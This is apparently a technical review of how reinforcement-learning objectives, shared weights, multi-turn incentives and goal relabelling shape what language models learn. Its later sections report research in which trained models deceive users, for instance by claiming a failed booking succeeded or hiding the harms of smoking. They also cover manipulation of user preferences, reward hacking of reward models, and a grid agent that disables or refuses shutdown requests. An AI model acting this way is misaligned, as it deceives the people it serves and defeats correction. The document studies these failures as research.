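At a success rate of 1%, an extra percentage point of success is worth 100 times as much under $\log p$ as under $p$. GRPO's weight is symmetric, so it is about 10 at success rates of both 1% and 99%. The weight of 100 is the limit for many responses per prompt. With 16 responses per prompt, rejection sampling's weight at $p=0.01$ is only about 15, because about 85% of the groups contain no correct response and the algorithm skips them.

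These weights partly offset how little the model learns from prompts it rarely answers correctly. Suppose each prompt has its own parameter, equal to the log-odds of a correct answer. Increasing that parameter raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. Under $h(p)=p$, the easier prompt, with $p=0.5$, therefore gets an average update about 25 times as large as the harder one, with $p=0.01$. GRPO reduces the ratio to about 5. Under $\log p$, the harder prompt gets an update about twice as large as the easier one.

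With only one prompt, the choice of $h$ cannot change the best policy. An increasing function of $p$ is highest where $p$ is highest. The same holds for many prompts if the model can answer all of them correctly, since $p = 1$ maximises every $h$. (This assumes that each prompt has a consistent answer key and that there is no penalty for leaving the starting model. With the penalty, $h$ affects how far it is worth moving $p$, even on a single prompt.)

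The choice of $h$ matters when a model can't do well on every prompt. Suppose it can reach at best either a 50% success rate on one prompt and 2% on another, or 25% on both. The first option has the higher average, 0.26 against 0.25, so REINFORCE favours it. The other two objectives favour the second option. The average of $\log p$ is −1.39 for the even split and −2.30 for the uneven one, and the arcsine averages are 1.05 and 0.93. $h$ therefore determines how to trade success on one prompt against success on another.

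Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to plain $p$, though they say the choice may affect how training proceeds. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can affect training a great deal when success is rare. Their method, TailRL, extends the $\log p$ objective to graded rewards. They trained models on mazes written out as text, starting from models that found a shortest path in 0.01% to about 1% of attempts. At the lower end, GRPO and a close relative of REINFORCE failed to learn reliably, while TailRL succeeded. The gap narrowed as the starting success rate rose. An unrestricted policy that always takes a shortest path would be optimal under all of these objectives, so the difference came from how training proceeded.

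Their experiment on speeding up computer programs had a similar result. The reward was the speed-up if the rewritten program was correct and 0 otherwise. The two standard methods mostly learned to copy the original program, which reliably earned a reward of 1. Even the best of 1,024 attempts averaged no speed-up with these methods, compared with a 7.7-times speed-up with TailRL.

### How shared weights connect prompts

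The obvious reply to the argument from separate problems is that no language model is a table with a row for each prompt. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update meant for one can change its behaviour on another. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If training updates the model on response $y$ to prompt $x$, the log-probability of a response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

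$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x') \approx \eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(x,y)$ is the weight that the algorithm gives to the response, positive if it wants more of it. The dot product measures how far the two responses depend on the same weights, and in the same direction. In a table with separate rows it is always zero for different prompts. In a network it can be positive, so that learning one prompt helps with the other (*transfer*), or negative, so that it hurts (*interference*).

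The odd-and-even prompts can show either effect. If rewarding 3 on the odd prompt strengthens a weight that makes 3 more likely after any prompt, the model gets worse at the even prompt. If it instead strengthens a weight that makes the answer match the requested parity, the model gets better at both. The reward table is identical in both cases, so the table alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

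Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested the effect by training a model on just two mathematics problems, one easy and one hard. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model learned the hard problem much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. A closely related easy problem did far less harm, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it slightly sped up learning or still slowed it. The two easy problems were about equally hard for the starting model, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. If the problems had been separate, neither easy problem should have changed how the model learned from its attempts at the hard one.

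Interference also occurred in experiments with larger sets of problems. In one case from *ReSI-Math* (2026), further training on a problem the model had partly forgotten raised its score on that problem from 11 to 16 correct answers out of 16, but its score on a related family of problems fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models gradually forget easy problems while training on hard ones.

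Nguyen and colleagues found a less visible harm. As their models trained on mathematics, accuracy on a single attempt rose, but after about 300 updates the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell below the starting model's. They also tracked how each update changed the probability of correct solutions that the starting model had written, mostly for problems outside the current batch. Updates increasingly lowered that probability. The second measurement is better evidence of interference, because the 256-attempt score could also fall if a model settled on one approach to each problem separately.

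### Transfer and interference between subjects

Developers usually want one model that can handle mathematics, programming, conversation and much else, so several groups have measured how training in one subject affects the others. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four subjects, both separately and together:

| Test | Before training | Trained on this subject only | Trained on all four together |
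|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 52.7 | 48.6 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 |

Joint training lowered scores by a few points in three subjects and raised them slightly in the fourth. These are single training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Training on one subject sometimes had a much larger effect on another. Training on programming alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6, while training on creative writing alone lowered it to 39.8. When Ding and colleagues trained on the subjects one after another, mathematics reached 66.5 and then fell to 57.7 during the later stages. A short return to mathematics restored it to 66.0 with little change in the other subjects.

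They also traced part of the damage to particular weights. After the question-answering stage had lowered the mathematics score, they moved a selected 9.8% of the network's units back towards their earlier values, without further training. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. Moving back a selected 1.3% recovered 20%, while moving back a random 1.3% recovered nothing. Because this intervention changed only the weights, it is more direct evidence for coupling through shared weights than a comparison of test scores.

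How training on one subject affects another often depends on which subject the model trains on and in what order. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars raised a model's mathematics score by 24 points, almost as much as training on mathematics itself. Training on mathematics raised the logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 for training on logic. The paper suggests that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in its earlier training on text, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability. If so, some of what looks like transfer between subjects is the recovery of older abilities. Order mattered most for science, where accuracy was 40.8% if the model trained on mathematics first and 25.4% if it did so afterwards.

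Researchers disagree about how seriously subjects interfere with each other when training mixes them from the start. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference across mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the mixed model scored 81.2 and a model trained only on mathematics scored 77.7, although only about a quarter of the mixed model's training problems were in mathematics. In programming, the mixed model scored slightly below the specialist.

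*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a more persistent drop in performance from mixing mathematics with open-ended conversation. Even when 90% of the training mix was mathematics, the model still did worse than one trained on mathematics alone. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that mixed training did clearly worse than separate training in mathematics, conversation and instruction following, with a smaller gap in programming.

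The choice of subjects probably explains part of the disagreement. Mathematics, programming and science all reward careful step-by-step reasoning, while conversation has a different kind of grader and favours a different style. But *To Mix or To Merge* also found gains from instruction following. Its model had first trained on 14 million worked examples, so the starting point may matter too.

The coupling is harder to measure than the formula suggests. Ding and colleagues found that one of two subjects, mathematics and question answering, was damaging the other even though their average updates were almost perpendicular across the whole network, which would suggest almost no interaction. The updates conflicted in some parts of the network and agreed in others, and these effects cancelled out in the overall comparison. Lin and colleagues found that successive updates can partly undo each other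 even when the updates for two subjects look compatible at any one moment. Their measure of this reversal predicted later damage better than a comparison of simultaneous updates did, but the correlation was only 0.40, with a wide margin of error.

Shared weights therefore make training on many prompts a connected problem in practice. How common a prompt is, how large its rewards are and which $h$ the algorithm uses can all affect what the model learns to do on other prompts. A chess network also shares its weights across positions, but the rules of chess link one position to the next as well, and no such rules link one prompt to another.

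Sharing weights between prompts still doesn't make some prompts better to receive than others. The proof that a per-prompt constant drops out of the average update relies only on response probabilities adding up to 1, which is true of any network, however many weights the prompts share. Two prompts can compete for the same weights, and the algorithm may prioritise success on one over success on the other, but adding 5 points to the reward for every response to either prompt would leave the best policy unchanged.

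## When a response can change the next instruction

So far, the instruction has stayed constant within an episode, and the model's responses could not affect the next one. In a conversation, the next instruction can depend on the model's response. A user who gets a confusing answer asks for an explanation, and one who likes the first chapter asks for a second. On a long task, an agent's early work shapes what people ask of it later, so the agent can influence the part of the augmented state that contains its goal. In chess, by contrast, a move changes the position but not what counts as winning.

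In the earlier conversion, the $g$ part of the state $(s,g)$ never changed. Now let $\mathcal{D}(x_2|x_1,y_1)$ be the probability that the next prompt is $x_2$ after the model gives response $y_1$ to prompt $x_1$. The result is still a Markov decision process with one reward function, but the best policy can be very different. An online post, *reward function learning the value function*, makes the general point that if an agent can't influence the process by which it learns its goal, learning the goal is like looking it up on a read-only list, whereas a process the agent can influence has different properties.

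### A two-turn example

Suppose a two-turn conversation starts with the prompt "give an odd number". Each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the grader adds a bonus of 5 to any answer to an "even" prompt. If the model answers the first prompt correctly, a coin flip decides whether the second prompt is "odd" or "even". If it answers wrongly, the second prompt is always "even". The model answers the second prompt correctly in either case.

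| First answer | Reward on turn 1 | Chance of "even" on turn 2 | Expected reward on turn 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 50% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | 100% | 6 | 6 |

The best policy gives the wrong answer first. Without the bonus, the correct answer would total 2 and the wrong one 1, so the best policy would answer correctly. It switches to giving the wrong answer first when the bonus exceeds 2.

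In single-turn training this bonus would be a harmless per-prompt constant. To see why it matters here, write out what the best first response maximises:

$$r(x_1,y_1) + \gamma \sum_{x_2} \mathcal{D}(x_2|x_1,y_1)\,\max_{y_2} r(x_2,y_2)$$

Adding a constant $f(x)$ to the reward for every prompt increases this by $f(x_1) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(x_2)\,|\,x_1,y_1]$. The $f(x_1)$ part is the same for every first response. The other part depends on $y_1$ whenever the response affects which prompt comes next. In the example it is 2.5 after a correct answer and 5 after a wrong one, and that difference of 2.5 outweighs the point the model loses by answering wrongly. (The example uses $\gamma = 1$. With a discount factor below 0.4, the correct answer would win again.)

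If the number of turns is fixed, a bonus of 5 on both prompts would have no effect, because the model would receive it on the second turn whatever it did on the first. But if the model can prolong the conversation, a bonus on every turn makes long conversations more rewarding.

This matters for reward models because fitting them to human comparisons leaves $f(x)$ undetermined. The two earlier reward models differed only in how highly they scored jokes and tax advice as topics. If developers used them to score every turn of a conversation, one would reward a model for steering the conversation from tax to jokes, and the other for the reverse.

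GRPO's comparison within a group doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents against a simulated user, samples a group of complete conversations for each task and uses their rewards to weight the agent's replies. Suppose that half of the conversations in a large group start with the correct answer, 3, and half with the wrong answer, 4. The average total reward is then 5.25. Conversations that start with 3 average 0.75 below that, and those that start with 4 average 0.75 above it, so the update favours the wrong answer. Comparing only replies to the same prompt, each by its own turn's reward, would favour the correct answer. But then the model would get no credit for a first reply that improved later turns, which is usually why developers train on whole conversations.

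### Which preferences should count

The bonus in this example is arbitrary, and a developer who noticed it could remove it. The problem is harder when the user's wishes change and there is no neutral way to score the change.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can change what their users want. Their model has an ordinary state $s$ and a variable $\theta$ for the user's preferences, which they define to include beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change both $s$ and $\theta$. This is the earlier goal-conditioned process with $\theta$ in place of $g$, but $\theta$ doesn't have to stay constant as $g$ did.

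In an appendix, they ask whether one could put $\theta$ in the state and use a single reward function. One can, but this leaves open which preferences should score a given step. Two obvious choices are the preferences that the user has at that step and the ones that the user had at the start:

$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)$$

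Here $H$ is the number of steps. The conversion with a constant goal used the reward $R^*((s,g),a) = R(s,a,g)$, which scores each step by the goal in the current state. This choice was uncontroversial because the current goal was always the initial one.

In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the material gives Bob "influenced" preferences at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his "natural" ones. The rewards are:

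| Bob's preferences | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts with his natural preferences, and the system can be scored by either his current or his initial preferences. Doing nothing for three steps earns 10 per step under either rule, for a total of 30. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100, then 100, then 100 under his current preferences, for a total of 100. Under his initial preferences, it earns −100 every time, for a total of −300. Scoring by current preferences therefore favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while scoring by initial preferences favours leaving him alone.

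The length of the conversation matters too. Over two steps, influencing Bob scores $-100 + 100 = 0$ by his current preferences, while doing nothing scores 20. The system needs at least three steps for influencing him to score higher than doing nothing.

Scoring by initial preferences also has problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, always showing him the material earns 300 over three steps and doing nothing earns −300. The best policy keeps him as he is, and would change him back if he lost interest by himself. Scoring by initial preferences can also encourage a system to change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet, which would give him preferences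 that make him miserable.

A defender of current preferences could reply that, if the numbers for Bob are right, influencing him really is best. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the rewards Bob gives at different times are on a common scale. They also consider letting natural Bob set a larger penalty for long conversations, so that influencing him is never the best option. Influenced Bob could then raise his own rewards, and the two could keep raising their numbers against each other forever.

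Another of their examples shows that the problem can arise even when both sets of preferences agree on what the system should do. One set gives a reward of 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing the user, and the other gives 25 and 20, so both favour doing nothing by 5 points. But influence moves the user to the second set, where every reward is 20 points higher. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing twice and then doing nothing earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. The constant 20 points are another form of the bonus for "even" prompts.

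### A fixed reward for any rule

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about whether a single fixed objective always exists. Let $U(\xi)$ be any rule that assigns a number to a complete history $\xi$ of states, preferences and actions. Then there is an ordinary Markov decision process, with one fixed reward function, in which a policy is optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of $U$ in the original problem.

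The construction has three parts:

1. The new state is the whole history so far, $h_t = (s_0,\theta_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,\theta_t)$.
2. Each action adds itself and its results to the history, with the same probabilities as before.
3. The reward is zero until the final step and then equals the score of the complete history:

$$\dot{R}(h_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} U(\xi) & \text{if } t = H-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

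Every history has the same probability and the same total in both problems, so the same policies are best. (Simpler rules need less memory. To score by current preferences, the state has to include only the current ones.)

This result extends the claim that all such training maximises one fixed reward from constant goals to goals that change, even when the agent causes the change. But the proof starts with $U$ already chosen. Scoring Bob by his current preferences gives a fixed reward that assigns 100 at the end of three steps of influence, while scoring him by his initial preferences gives another that assigns −300 for the same history. Since every rule can be written as a fixed reward, being able to write a rule this way is no reason to prefer it.

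The mathematics of the problem may not determine which rule to use either. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired user, Diana, to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to influencing Bob. A formula that depends only on the rewards and transitions must give the same answer in both cases.

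Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that they often recommend doing nothing. One of the cautious rules permits only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every possible set of preferences, which leaves only inaction in both Bob's and Diana's cases.

Developers may choose a rule unintentionally through the way they collect feedback. Thumbs-up ratings after each reply reflect the user's current preferences. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) infers a similar signal from each user turn in chat logs, namely a hidden rating and whether the assistant followed the instruction. A single rating at the end of a conversation reflects the user's final preferences. In Bob's case, scoring by final preferences would favour influence more than any other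 rule, giving 300 for three steps of influence and 30 for doing nothing. Scoring long simulated conversations with a reward model fitted in advance to what a user wants comes closest to scoring by initial preferences.

### Accepting, resisting or causing a change

The same choice arises when a user changes an instruction. Suppose a two-turn conversation again starts with "give an odd number", and the user has a 50% chance of switching to "even" for the second turn. The model answers 3 on the first turn. It can also add a sentence that persuades the user to keep the original instruction, or one that persuades the user to switch. Either sentence always works and reduces the reward by 0.1. On the second turn, the model follows the user's most recent instruction.

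| How the grader scores turn 2 | Add nothing | Prevent the switch | Cause the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the current instruction | **2** | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| By the current instruction, plus 5 if it is "even" | 4.5 | 1.9 | **6.9** |
| By the first instruction | 1.5 | **1.9** | 0.9 |

The best policy accepts a change under the first rule, causes one under the second, and prevents one under the third. (Under the third rule, a model that could disregard the new instruction would do better still. It would add nothing, answer 3 on both turns and earn 2.)

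Now suppose training includes only conversations in which the user repeats the same instruction, whatever the model adds. The extra sentences would then reduce the reward by 0.1 without any benefit, so all three rules would have the same best policy, which is to answer each prompt correctly and add nothing. Training on constant instructions can therefore produce a perfect score without determining how the model will treat a change of instruction.

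Once the instruction can change, it matters whether we describe the reward table as one function or as many. With a constant instruction, "the model has one goal, which is to answer whatever prompt it gets" and "each prompt gives the model a new goal" were equivalent. But a model whose one goal is to follow the current instruction has no reason to resist a new one, while a model that takes on the goal of giving odd numbers, and judges the rest of the conversation by that goal, does. Even the first model might resist other changes, such as a change to the rule that it should follow current instructions.

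*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) formally defines corrigibility and goal tampering for agents whose goals other people may want to change. The state includes the agent's goal, and the agent evaluates the future by its current goal, even though it expects to act on a new goal after a change. A goal is *corrigible* if guaranteeing that it would survive any authorised update never changes which actions are best, so an agent with a corrigible goal gains nothing by avoiding the update. Hudson separately defines *goal tampering* as the case in which an agent does better by causing its own goal to change.

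Hudson illustrates this difficulty using an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. On the way, it must pass a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. An agent that values only the target goes straight there and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent takes a detour to press the button. If the designer instead rewards it for accepting requests, it goes back over the tile to trigger more of them.

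Hudson's solution gives the agent a way to refuse an update without penalty, then rewards it as though it had refused, with a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. In the odd-and-even case, under the third rule, a model that could refuse the switch would expect 2 for adding nothing and 1.9 for adding either sentence. Under the new reward, the model receives these amounts whether or not it refuses, plus $\delta$ if it accepts. Its best choice is now to add nothing and accept, for $2 + \delta$. The model receives this reward as soon as it chooses and doesn't count later rewards, so it gains nothing from protecting its goal for the future.

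The method works only if preventing a switch reduces the model's reward at least slightly. Otherwise, the model would be indifferent between including the sentence that prevents the switch and leaving it out. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal under which having a particular goal has no value in itself, and finds that it produced the intended behaviour in small grid worlds.

### Training on one response at a time

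However, developers often use single-turn training, in which the prompt may contain a long conversation but the response has no effect on which prompt comes next. In the two-turn example, the model would then receive 1 for answering 3 to the odd prompt and 0 for answering 4, with no bonus for a later "even" prompt. Carroll and colleagues classify standard training from human feedback as single-turn in this sense, if a whole response counts as a single action.

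The reply is correct about the incentive to steer later instructions, but there are two qualifications.

A policy can influence people even if it gets no reward for the later effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that maximises only the next click. It will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes users distrust its later recommendations. A longer horizon would help here, because the loss of trust would reduce later rewards. Like clickbait, flattery by a chatbot can earn its reward immediately, within a single reply.

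The score for a single response may also include its later effects. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that picks one video at a time but scores each by how long the user is likely to keep watching during the whole session. If its developers repeatedly deploy it, collect new data and retrain it, then under ideal conditions it converges on the policy that is best for the session. A similar grader for the two-turn example would score the first response by the conversation's expected total, which is 4.5 for the correct answer and 6 for the wrong one. Training on single responses would then favour the wrong answer. So the incentive depends on both what the score measures and how many turns the model writes in training.

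### Evidence from training on conversations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. Two of their settings had two turns, so the first reply could affect what happened next.

In one setup, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers arranged that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. As in the two-turn example, a worse first answer leads to a more rewarding second turn. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic because it builds in the benefit of the harmful choice.

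The other setting comes closer to changing the instruction. A user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to question whether the user should travel at all. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the lying stopped, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, and so into withdrawing the instruction it couldn't carry out.

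Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a better training method would produce in conversations of the same length.

The more recent *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learn to exploit a simulated user with phrasings that draw extra hints or more favourable replies. Its experiment compared a user with very predictable replies to one with more varied replies. Agents trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and did so sooner, but the paper reports that their real ability at the tasks got worse. The higher rewards alone could mean only that a predictable user is easier to work with, but the loss of ability suggests that the agents had learned to exploit the user.

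*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. A reward model scored each reply in light of the conversation so far, and the model's reward was the average of these scores. The model still learned to exploit the reward model, partly with the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. Those tricks earned high scores even when no further turn followed, so they are better evidence of a flawed reward model than of an attempt to steer the patient. Because the scores are averaged, a model can't raise its reward just by prolonging the conversation, but it could still do so by steering towards topics that the reward model scores highly.

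In much of this training, the agent has little opportunity to change what the user wants. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes that tests of tool-using agents usually pair the agent with a simulated user who knows the full task from the start. Good questions help the agent by revealing more of the task, but they don't change it. Formally, the goal is fixed and the agent observes only part of it.

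A few simulated users can change their minds. The instructions for the simulated user in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) let it "realize a different need", an option marked as rare. During training, a grader rewards the model for ignoring such a change if it checks the result against the original task, and for accepting the change if it checks against the new one.

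## What an agent must learn in order to serve many goals

The proof that the best policies coincide does not show what a network has to learn to follow them. A wide range of goals lets a training algorithm learn more from each attempt. It can also force the trained policy to contain information about its environment that a policy for one goal could do without.

### Reusing a failed attempt

Suppose the model answers 4 to "give an odd number". Ordinary training uses only one entry of the reward table, the reward of 0 for that prompt and answer. But 4 is a correct answer to "give an even number", so *goal relabelling* pairs it with that prompt and trains on the pair as a success.

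This requires a reward of a particular form:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ satisfies } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the grader can check an answer against any instruction, a single answer fills in a whole column of the table. The equivalence between one reward function and many doesn't require such a grader. It would also hold for a table of random numbers, where knowing the reward for 4 on one prompt wouldn't help predict the reward for 4 on the other. If there is only one goal, the table has only one row, so there are no other rows to fill in.

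*Hindsight Experience Replay* introduced a technique that stores each attempt twice after the episode ends, once with its original goal and once with a goal the agent reached. The paper's analogy is a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The player can still learn that the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" used a row of bits. Each action flipped one bit, the goal was to match a random target row, and the agent received −1 for every step until it did. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent almost never reaches the target by chance, and nearly every reward it receives is −1. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits. It solved up to 50 with relabelling, which treats a state the agent actually reached as if it had been the goal. In another test, a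 simulated robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck or lift an object to a target. A standard algorithm solved none of these three tasks without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it.

Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every episode. Learning was faster still when the target varied, so the paper recommends training on many goals even if only one matters.

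The method makes two assumptions. First, it must be easy to find a goal that a given outcome satisfies. For the robot arm, this is the object's final position. Second, the goal can affect what the agent does but not how the environment responds. The imagined version of AlphaZero that sometimes plays to lose violates this second assumption. A lost game of ordinary chess looks like a success at losing, but if the goal had been to lose, the opponent would also have been trying to lose and would have replied differently. Conversations can have the same problem, because a user who asked for an even number would react differently to 4 than one who asked for an odd number.

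### Relabelling instructions

It is harder to find a goal that a piece of text satisfies. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) applied hindsight to instruction following. Zhang, Yao and colleagues later found a simple way to use it with reinforcement learning in *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). They treat an instruction as a task plus a list of constraints. If a response fails some constraints, they delete those from the instruction and give the response a reward of 1.

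For example, suppose the instruction asks for two paragraphs about a law, in capital letters, without the word "court". A response that uses the word but meets the other requirements fails, though the same response would succeed if the instruction didn't ban the word.

The model writes six responses to each instruction, and the method picks two failures to replay. Early in training, the method favours responses that the model was uncertain about while writing. Later, it gives more weight to those that meet most of the constraints. Training uses both the original and the relabelled examples, so the same response counts as a failure under one instruction and a success under another. In the odd-and-even case, the update would make 4 less likely after the odd prompt and more likely after the even one. Since the two examples differ only in the instruction, the model has to learn what distinguishes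 the instructions.

The method pairs each replayed response with a different instruction from the one the model was answering when it wrote the response, and it corrects for this mismatch with a ratio. If the model gave the token 4 a 20% chance after the odd prompt and now gives it a 60% chance after the even one, the ratio is 3. The algorithm ignores successful tokens whose ratio is too far above 1, so it discards some of the replayed data. Zhang and colleagues found that the model still learned more from the same number of prompts than it did without replay.

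They trained three small models on about 16,000 instructions and compared the method with two kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning. One gave a reward only if a response met every constraint, and the other gave partial credit. The scores below are percentages of instructions that the models followed completely, on two tests:

| Model and test | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Replay of random failures | Replay of selected failures |
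|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The full method did best in all six rows. Replaying random failures beat partial credit in five of them, which suggests that relabelling itself helps. But choosing the failures well sometimes mattered more. On IFEval, it accounts for 3.7 of the 4.5 points that Llama gained over partial credit.

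Deleting constraints can only produce an easier version of the same instruction. In *AgentHER* (2026), a language model instead reads a summary of what a failed agent achieved and writes a new, plausible request that the agent's work fully satisfies. A second model then checks the request against the record. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robots that follow natural-language commands. When a robot fails at a task it can't yet do, the method relabels each failed attempt with the task the robot did accomplish, so that progress on those tasks can carry over to the hard one.

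The method suits mathematics less well. A wrong answer to one equation may be right for another, but the steps that led to it would still be wrong.

### What a policy for many goals must contain

Relabelling makes it easier to learn many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if a policy is good enough at enough multi-step goals, however it learned them, someone could work out approximately how its environment behaves from the policy alone.

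In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. A *world model* is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with bounded error.

The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these, or a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

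The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. For any such agent with a deterministic policy and $n$ above 1, the estimates satisfy

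$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at depth 11 is $\sqrt{0.5/(10 \times 0.9)}$, or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 101, the bound is about 0.07, and the range narrows to between 0.43 and 0.57. Greater depth can also offset a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has a bound of about 0.07 at depth 1,001.

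The bound is much less informative for rare events. If the transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen.

### Asking the policy either-or questions

The proof works by giving the agent choices between two goals and observing its first action. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 30% of the time. The agent chooses a goal by first stepping left or right, and then must push the door ten times. If it stepped left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times; otherwise, the door must open more than $r$ times.

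| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left between $r=2$ and $r=3$. Anyone who observes the switch can infer, without seeing the door, that the probability of a push opening it is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes would narrow the range. An agent with a failure rate above zero may choose the slightly less likely result when the two are close, which makes the switching point less precise. The proof needs only about $n$ goals of this kind for each transition, not every goal of depth $n$.

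The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals must be met at the next step, even an optimal policy gives no information about the value of any transition probability. To get through the door in one step, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It should push if pushing works 30% of the time and kicking 10%, and also if the figures are 90% and 60%.

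One multi-step goal isn't enough to recover the environment either. A deterministic policy for a single goal specifies one action for each situation, and those actions could be best in many different environments. Richens and colleagues note that recovering all the transition probabilities requires the policy for several goals.

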